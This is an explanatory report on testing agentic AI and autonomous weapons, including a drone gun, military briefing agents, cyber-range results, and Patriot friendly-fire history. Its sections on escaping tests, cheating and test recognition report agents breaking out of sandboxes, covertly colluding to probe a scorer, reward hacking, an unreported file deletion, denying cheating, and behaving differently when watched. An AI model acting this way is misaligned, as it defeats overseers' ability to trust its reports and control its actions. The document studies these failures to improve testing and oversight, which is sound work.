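About 18 per cent of briefings would contain a mistake. At two a day, that is 133 faulty briefings a year. To average no more than one a year, the agent could get at most 1 step in 14,600 wrong. By the zero-failure bound, testers would need 2,190 briefings without a mistake to show this. That would take three years at one site, and the agent's memory would be changing throughout.

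Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step were equally hard, a 30 per cent completion rate would imply 96.3 per cent success per step. Halving the error rate per step would raise the completion rate to 55 per cent, and 99.9 per cent success per step would raise it to 97 per cent. Improvements that look small at each step can therefore take an agent from usually failing to almost always succeeding.

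The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts that Mythos Preview would complete 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. With ten attempts, the difference could be due to chance, or most failures could have come at a few hard steps late in the attack. The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes. If the base's agent noticed and repaired four of every five mistakes, it would spoil only about 4 per cent of its briefings. But one mistake can make others harder to notice. An agent that misreads the date may look up both the flight plans and the weather forecast for the wrong day, and find that they agree.

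### Eight assumptions

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how these properties affect military testing. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed a dozen experts. They worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. This produced eight assumptions, and they concluded that agents weaken all of them.

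| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can represent many cases | Two proposals to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to read while it works |
| The system's connections are fixed | The agent may gain tools, databases and other agents after approval |
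| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on the one before, so early differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, and a sensible change can look just like a misreading of orders |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Three agents can each write a valid plan for a different timetable |
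| A person can supervise the system | The operator may not know what the agent will do next, or have time to stop it |

An agent can therefore pass every test the procedures require without giving anyone good reason to expect it to behave the same way in use. Richard and colleagues say the fault lies in the argument that connects the test results to the claim about the fielded system, the part of an assurance case that officials are least likely to examine.

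Their study has important limits, because they inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and testing methods and ran no experiments. They also saw only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Still, several of the weaknesses follow from how agents work. For example, under a rule that requires retesting after each software update, a change in an agent's memory wouldn't trigger a retest.

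### The Pentagon's Agent Network

Richard and colleagues analyse hypothetical scenarios but begin with a real system, Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project builds on work by Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents, and by Palantir, whose technology underpins the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a Maven user can select a target detected by AI, compare the available weapons and order the strike in one interface.

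The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and by that description it isn't an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. But the agents influence which targets a commander considers. Richard and colleagues argue that a system that chooses which sources to query has already taken over part of the decision, because its choice determines what the commander knows. Commanders can't choose a good option that the agents never presented, even though they can reject bad ones.

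Omissions are also harder to test for than bad suggestions, because nobody sees them. Testers could insert developments into the data for an exercise, such as a missile battery that has moved or a school that has reopened beside a target, and count how many the agents report to the commander. They would need to repeat each exercise many times, since the agents might report the school in one run and leave it out of the next.

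The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but its announcement gave no pass criteria. It also promised "aggressive timelines". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The department's guidebook for testing autonomous systems doesn't supply the missing criteria, because it excludes such decision aids.

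### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues found no support in the public record for a broad claim such as "the system is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims instead and assess which methods could produce evidence for each.

| Claim | Methods that could support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works in a defined role and setting | Operating envelopes like those for driverless cars | Enemies make military conditions harder to define |
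| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks right | Scoring of each step, rules about the order of actions, other models as judges | Labelling is costly, and model judges are unreliable |
| The system checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | A rule checker between the model and its tools | Many goals are too vague to become rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs from the same starting state, monitoring in use | A good average can hide severe instability in particular cases |
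| Testers can find what caused a change | Detailed logs, replays, trials with altered memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on an error in time | Rollback, records of which conclusions rest on which memories | Damage builds up before every copy has changed |
| Testers can measure and explain how a team of agents differs from its members | Trials of different team structures, red-team attacks on the whole team | Tests cover only the scenarios that testers choose |
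| Testers can observe and probe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages, structured handovers | Standards for handovers are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a team's failure to its origin | Deliberate faults, independent checks at each handover | Checks catch malformed messages but miss well-formed false ones |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in a team | Measures of how the team's behaviour changes over time | Nobody has validated the thresholds for an alarm |

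Richard and colleagues consider four kinds of evidence the most promising, provided the methods mature: a bounded role, correctness judged step by step, rules enforced during operation, and measured variation between runs. Enforced rules look strongest for an armed system, because a checker that stops the base's agent from sending anything to the gun's computer works the same way regardless of what the agent remembers or how it reasoned. Variation is the easiest to measure. Testers could restore the same memory 50 times, ask for the same briefing each time, and count how many of the briefings include the air show.

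Step-by-step scoring is harder because somebody has to read the steps. A briefing agent that produces 730 trajectories a year, each with 20 steps, creates 14,600 steps to check. Testers can give much of this work to another language model, but Richard and colleagues report that such judges sometimes change their verdict when testers reword the scoring guide without changing its meaning. In the first benchmark comparing these judges with experts, no judge did well on every type of task. Richard and colleagues recommend using model judges to explore and to decide what people should check first, but not to certify a system.

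Claims about teams of agents have the weakest evidence. Each added agent multiplies the combinations to test, and most reported gains from better coordination are too small to trust. Richard and colleagues cite ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

One method they discuss would suit the base well. The authority could keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, give it a sample of each week's live tasks, and compare its briefings with the working agent's. If the frozen copy's briefing mentions the gliding club and the working agent's doesn't, something has probably gone wrong in the working agent's memory. But the frozen copy would slowly fall out of date, so some differences would be improvements in the working agent.

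### Agents that attack networks

Cyberattack is one of the easiest fields in which to test agents, because success is easy to recognise. Testers can let an agent attack a cyber range, which is a simulated network, without harming anyone. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, without human help. The range simulates a company network that had been through a security review, and its designers did not plant a way in. By contrast, the network that Mythos Preview had beaten in April was small and weakly defended.

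GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

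By the zero-failure bound, 12 successes in 12 runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra fails less than about 22 per cent of the time on this network under these conditions. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed on others. Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

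Any autonomous defender will have to face such attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to these results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A defence tested in 2025 against human intruders, or against agents that usually stopped halfway, needs new tests.

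### Agents that defend networks

There is much less published evidence about autonomous defence. The AI Security Institute acknowledged earlier in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether systems could find and repair software vulnerabilities before an attack, a skill related to but different from deciding which machines to disconnect during one. In its 2025 final, the competing systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43.

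Live trials have begun. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government's cyber coordination centre is exploring ways to use the most capable models safely in cyber defence across the public sector. Such trials can show whether the models cope with old equipment, incomplete records and unexpected staff behaviour, all of which a simulated network may leave out.

Like the gun, a defensive agent can fail by missing an attack or by acting when there is none. If a hospital network produces 2,000 harmless alerts a day and an agent wrongly disconnects a machine in response to 1 in 1,000 of them, it disconnects two machines a day, one of which might hold records that a surgeon needs. On a test range with no patients or staff, an agent that disconnected everything at the first alert would get a perfect score.

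The range therefore needs simulated users who depend on the network, and testers should measure interruptions to their work as well as break-ins. They could run a strong attacking agent 12 times with the defender switched off and 12 times with it on. If the attacker won every undefended run and no defended one, the defender would clearly be having an effect, but after only 12 defended runs its true failure rate could still be about one in five. The testers would also need several different attackers, because the defender might have learned to stop only one.

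### When agents escape the test

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and broken into real companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents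 in a British safety evaluation had also taken unauthorised actions online.

An agent's test environment can itself be dangerous to people and systems outside it. It needs its own specification, monitor and red team before the first run. Testers should give the agent no real passwords and no access to any system they aren't prepared to lose.

The failure at OpenAI also undermines tests of single agents. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. If a military network will run hundreds of copies of an agent, testers have to run hundreds of copies too, and check whether supposedly separate copies are influencing one another.

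### Cheating

The agents' interest in the scorer is an extreme case of a common problem. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets credit for a task without properly doing it. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case from the 25 scenarios. An agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

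GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

At those rates, the base's agent would cheat on about 6 of its 730 briefings a year with the best model and about 458 with the worst. The actual numbers could be higher or lower, because preparing a briefing may offer more or fewer shortcuts than Gray Swan's scenarios. But the gap between models is large enough that the choice of model matters a great deal, and testers should test the agent again whenever its model changes. They should also build the shortcuts that the real job offers into their tests.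 For example, if the officer asks for a schedule without conflicts, the agent might drop a flight plan that causes one.

Cheating also inflates the scores that testers use to judge ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks without cheating. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. A rule in the agent's instructions is therefore a poor substitute for a rule that a separate program enforces.

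Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. When the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks in July, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Testers have to compare the record of what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on office work is a warning sign of how an agent would behave when lives depend on it. The connection isn't obvious, but there is some evidence for it. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. A high rate of cheating on easy tasks is stronger evidence of danger than a low rate is of safety, because high-stakes work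 may bring pressures that the easy tasks lack.

### Teams of agents

Agent Network is a group of agents, and groups have problems that single agents don't. Suppose the base divides the briefing among three agents, one for flight plans, one for weather and one that writes the text. If the flight-plan agent relies on a rumour to report that the air show is cancelled, the writing agent may present the cancellation as fact. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can seem more credible each time another agent relays it. Whether the error grows or fades depends more on the team's structure than on the error itself.

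Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Adding group chats or having the agents criticise one another's work didn't reliably help. An authority could easily appoint a safety lead by making one agent responsible for checking that every briefing covers civil air traffic. It would still have to test the team, since a safety lead built on the same model may overlook the same things as the other agents.

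Agents that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, so certifying each one does not certify the pair. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who used them together got harmful results 43 per cent of the time.

### War games

Researchers use war games to study how language models advise in crises that nobody can stage. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found escalation in all five of the older models they tested.

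These results are disturbing, but they don't establish how an agent would advise a real commander. The models may treat a war game as fiction, where a nuclear strike adds drama. Most simulated crises also have no agreed right answer, so testers face the oracle problem again. And the three models in Payne's study are no longer the newest, so an authority would have to repeat the games with the model it intends to use.

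Comparisons within a study are more useful than the headline figure. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games but much more aggressive in those with a deadline. A tester who had tried only open-ended games would have called it cautious. Military users nearly always have deadlines, so a test of an advisory agent should vary the time available, as well as the stakes and the wording of the orders. It should also check whether the agent's advice changes for reasons an officer would accept.

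### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so the test may reveal little about how it usually behaves. Tests often have invented names, unusually tidy files or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, and models are trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI. Models do sometimes reason about how testers will grade them. The agents in OpenAI's July failure had beliefs, some of them wrong, about what the scorer would check.

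Because of this, even a large test can provide very little evidence. Suppose testers give the base's agent 300 opportunities to cheat and it takes none. By the zero-failure bound, it cheats less than 1 per cent of the time. But if it recognised 90 per cent of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 30 were informative, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. If it recognised them all, the testers have learned only that it can behave well. Testers rarely know how many tests the agent recognised.

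Evaluators respond mainly by making tests more realistic. They can build tests from recorded tasks, leaving in the clutter and spelling mistakes, and check whether a model can tell them from real work. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Some researchers also look inside the network for activity linked to being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse, which would mean that its original score was too good.

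For the base, the best remedy is probably a dry run like the one for the gun. The agent would receive live data and write a briefing every 12 hours for several months, while a person prepared the briefings the officer actually used. Nothing would mark this work as a test, because the data and the task would be real. Testers would still have to stage rare events, such as an attacker sending a false flight plan, and the agent is most likely to recognise those as tests.

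The opposite mistake is also dangerous. After hundreds of exercises, an agent may take a real emergency for another exercise and recommend something it would consider harmless in a simulation. Testers should therefore present some real tasks as exercises and some exercises as real, under conditions where neither can cause harm, and require the agent to act the same way in both.

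## Testing human supervision

The officer who reads the agent's briefing and activates the gun is also part of the system and can fail, either by letting a wrong decision by the machine go ahead or by overruling a right one. Testers can measure how often each happens. Until they do, the fact that an officer supervises the gun is no evidence that it will attack fewer harmless objects. Measuring this is still difficult, and the Department of Defense considers its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines "not yet comprehensive or mature".

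### Three kinds of control

An officer can approve each shot, watch the gun and stop it if necessary, or only activate it. The main difference is that if the officer does nothing after activation, the gun does not fire in the first case but can fire in the other two.

| Officer's role | If the officer does nothing | What testers have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot | The gun holds its fire | How often the officer approves a wrong target or refuses a right one, and how long each decision takes |
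| Can stop a shot | The gun fires | How often the officer notices a wrong target and stops the gun in time |
| Only activates the gun | The gun stays off, but once active it fires without further checks | Whether the officer notices wrong settings, missing information or unsuitable conditions beforehand |

A gun that waits for an officer to approve each target is no longer autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but it can become autonomous in practice if the officer approves everything. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws this lesson from more than 35 years of work on the US Army's Patriot air defence system. He writes that such systems had to operate under "positive human control". Like the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", that phrase did not specify anything definite that testers could measure. In his experience, developers and users considered the requirement met if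 somebody was at the console.

### Forty seconds

Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second, the gun's sensors detect it at 1,500 metres, and the gun must stop it before it comes within 300 metres. The time available is:

`(1,500 − 300) / 30 = 40 seconds`

Ten drones at once, two more than the operating envelope allows, would leave one officer less than four seconds for each, because the machine uses some of the 40 seconds available. If the sensors take six seconds to confirm the tracks and the gun takes two seconds to aim at and hit the last drone, the officer has 32 seconds, or about three per drone.

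The officer could approve all ten with one press, but would then have to notice if any of the ten symbols on screen was a glider. A second officer would double the time available for each decision, provided no track went unchecked because each officer assumed the other was checking it.

An officer who can only stop the gun may have even less time, because the gun can fire as soon as it has confirmed a track. Designers could make it wait 20 seconds for an objection when a single drone approaches, but during an attack by ten, that wait might let some through.

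### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, Patriot crews had about a minute to make a similar decision, which wasn't enough. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first advised crews not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and then reduced the crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned of the danger in a 1992 paper.

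On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began tracking it. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the jet an identification request and received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both people on board the Tornado.

The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found many contributing causes:

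- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other air traffic.
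- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without its normal links to headquarters. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The American investigation blamed the failed identification equipment and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. Checking whether supervisors follow the rules is therefore a poor test of whether they can catch the machine's errors.

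After the first shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Patriot missiles nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of the second shootdown differ. Hawley writes that radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no real target to intercept, the missile hit the jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's explanation that two batteries and a command centre each mistook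 the jet for a missile and became more confident because the others agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch.

The accounts also differ on the consequences. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. In either account, testing each operator alone could easily have missed the problem, which was either a misunderstood order or people confirming one another's mistake.

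The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board found that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It called for more human control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

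The drone gun would face a similar imbalance. If ten hostile drones approached the base each year, the gun would detect 7,300 harmless tracks for each hostile drone.

More human control also had a drawback. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

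### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that people may follow such a system even when other information contradicts it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants did five practice rounds and then ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, they received advice after answering, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

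People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. This is a reason to test officers after a short AI course rather than assume it helped. However, the percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they don't measure mistakes.

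Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as AI knowledge.

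The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether an AI system or a person, had supposedly been tested extensively. That is encouraging, because supervisors should respond to evidence about reliability. But training may not explain the whole difference between the groups. The cadets had volunteered, and they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public's score was barely better than guessing, so following advice was more reasonable for them. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

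Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. For the cadets, it is based on 516 trials, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, so they had nothing to change.

Distrust of an automated system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

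The experiment is only a rough guide to supervising the gun. It always prompted participants to reconsider, so it didn't test whether they would notice an error unprompted, as an officer with only a stop button must. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while the gun should almost never be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. Better identification software could therefore make the officer worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

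### The 2026 debate in Washington

The US war with Iran made the speed of human checking a political issue. Kahn and colleagues report that American commanders used the Maven Smart System to get, in minutes, information that had previously taken hours or days. Before the war, a unit of 20 people using Maven had matched the targeting performance of a 2003 Iraq war operation that needed more than 2,000 people.

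During the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 165 people, most of them children. Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. Outdated intelligence was the likely cause, according to *Top US intelligence officials set to testify about Iran war*, a news report republished by MCAC.

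Those findings don't establish that AI chose the school. Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified it as a target and whether a person had checked. The technology scholar Kevin Baker has alleged that Maven relied on old information, since the school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes claims that Claude was involved in the strike as speculation.

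If outdated data did cause the strike, extra time alone might not have prevented it. Somebody who checks a target against the database it came from will find that the two agree. A useful check needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph of the building.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions. Responsibility and control are separate issues, because a person can be responsible for a strike without having had a fair chance to notice that the target was wrong. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*,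 still urged lawmakers to ask the Pentagon how it uses AI in targeting and protects civilians.

### How to test a supervisor

Testers can measure how often officers catch the software's mistakes by planting some. With the gun unloaded, they could make its software propose firing at a recorded glider and see whether the officer refuses. If officers catch all 30 planted errors, the zero-failure bound puts their miss rate below about 10 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take 300 errors without a miss. Testers should spread the errors over many officers, because one unusually alert officer's results are a poor guide to how the others would perform.

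The planted errors must also be rare enough that officers aren't waiting for them. At one per 12-hour shift, planting 300 would take 150 days at one base. That is still far more frequent than real errors, since a gun at its harm limit selects a wrong target about once a century. The general whose email prompted Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An officer who catches 90 per cent of planted errors may do much worse after years without a real one.

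The authority could keep planting errors after the gun enters service, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. A separate program would have to block the shot if the officer approved a planted target. Officers might start refusing to fire on real drones because they suspect a test, so testers have to count wrong refusals too. Each one counts toward the few misses that the mission requirement allows.

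How often officers overrule the gun does not, by itself, measure how well they supervise it. Suppose the gun makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them planted errors, and the officer refuses 20, an override rate of 2 per cent. If those 20 are the planted errors, the officer has done a perfect job. If only two of the 20 refused proposals are errors, the officer has approved 18 wrong targets and let 18 drones through by refusing correct proposals.

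Workload trials show when supervision breaks down. Testers should vary the number of drones, the hour of the shift and the number of radio calls, and record both kinds of mistake. If officers catch 95 per cent of errors with one drone in the air but only 60 per cent with eight, the authority can't use the first figure for a large attack. Some trials should also include situations the officers haven't practised. Hawley reports that the Army changed Patriot training after 2003 to include similar incidents, but that crews still made such mistakes in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

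The stop control needs a test that includes the officer, because the abort rule's half-second limit starts only when the officer presses the button, after recognising the problem. If the gun displays its target three seconds before firing, and the officer takes four seconds to recognise a glider and press the button, the gun could fire 75 rounds in 1.5 seconds and still pass the abort test. Those rounds cannot be stopped in flight, whereas a Patriot operator can abort a missile after launch. Testers should also pause exercises at random and ask the officer what the gun will do next, since in Hawley's account the F/A-18 pilot died because an officer misjudged what the weapon would do.

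Testing an officer who only activates the gun is easier because there is no 40-second limit. Testers can leave an air show out of a briefing or set the wrong firing zone, and see whether the officer notices. The gun needs about 730 activations a year at one base, so testers can hide many such errors among routine activations.

All these trials should start while engineers can still change the design. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blases several military accidents partly on development methods that gathered operators' feedback too late. Hawley told him that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

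### Whether a human check adds safety at machine speed

Both Patriot inquiries offer some support for human checks. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, and British investigators thought that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. People can use information that the machine lacks, such as a phone call from air traffic control about a lost pilot. The West Point results suggest that trained people can resist bad advice.

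Hawley is more doubtful. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they are poor at watching for rare failures and slow to take over. He accepts that defending against large missile attacks requires a high level of automation, since operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise identifies people's over-reliance on military AI, rather than the technology itself, as the main danger.

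These views conflict less than they seem to, because the value of a check depends on how much time and information the officer has. An officer with 30 seconds and a separate camera may well catch a glider that the software has mistaken for a drone, but probably won't with three seconds and the same picture as the software. Some of the benefit may come from the delay itself, as the Tornado case suggests, and designers can build in a delay without adding a person.

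The authority can find out whether supervision by an officer helps with its own gun by running the same staged attacks with and without one. If officers catch few planted errors when ten drones attack, the authority shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard in such attacks. It could still rely on them to decide when to activate the gun, and to shut it down when air traffic control reports an airliner off course.

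## Combining the evidence, and retesting after changes

By this stage the authority has results from a dry run, simulations, red teams, proofs, tests of the monitor and trials with officers. Each covers something the others leave out, and none alone justifies switching on the gun. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The idea grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems.

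### Claims, evidence and argument

The claim that the gun will select no more than 1 in 7.3 million harmless tracks rests on evidence from the dry run, in which the software selected none of 21.9 million harmless tracks. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the recorded traffic resembles future traffic, the tracks were close enough to independent, and the base will run the same software that the testers ran. Any of these reasons can be wrong even if the testers counted correctly.

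People often leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim because the connection seems obvious. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found this gap in a published case about an advanced AI model. The case placed evidence directly under the claim that the model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence was sufficient.

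### A short case for the drone gun

If the tests have gone well, the top claim might read, "Version 4 of the gun, used at this base within its operating envelope, will meet its harm limit and its mission requirement until 30 June." The table lists the claims beneath it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The gun selects no more than 1 in 7.3 million harmless tracks in ordinary traffic | Statistical: a dry run at 100 bases, with 21.9 million harmless tracks and no mistakes | Traffic at this base may be unusual |
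| Rare conditions don't push the error rate over the limit | Simulated: gliders, haze and flocks of birds, in a simulator checked against 300 real flights | The simulator may leave something out |
| **Weakest link:** attackers can't make the gun fire at harmless objects | Adversarial: 50 failed attempts by a red team with full access to the software | An enemy may try thousands of tricks |
| The decision logic obeys the firing and abort rules | Proved: a check of every reachable state, and a proof about the code | The sensors may supply wrong data |
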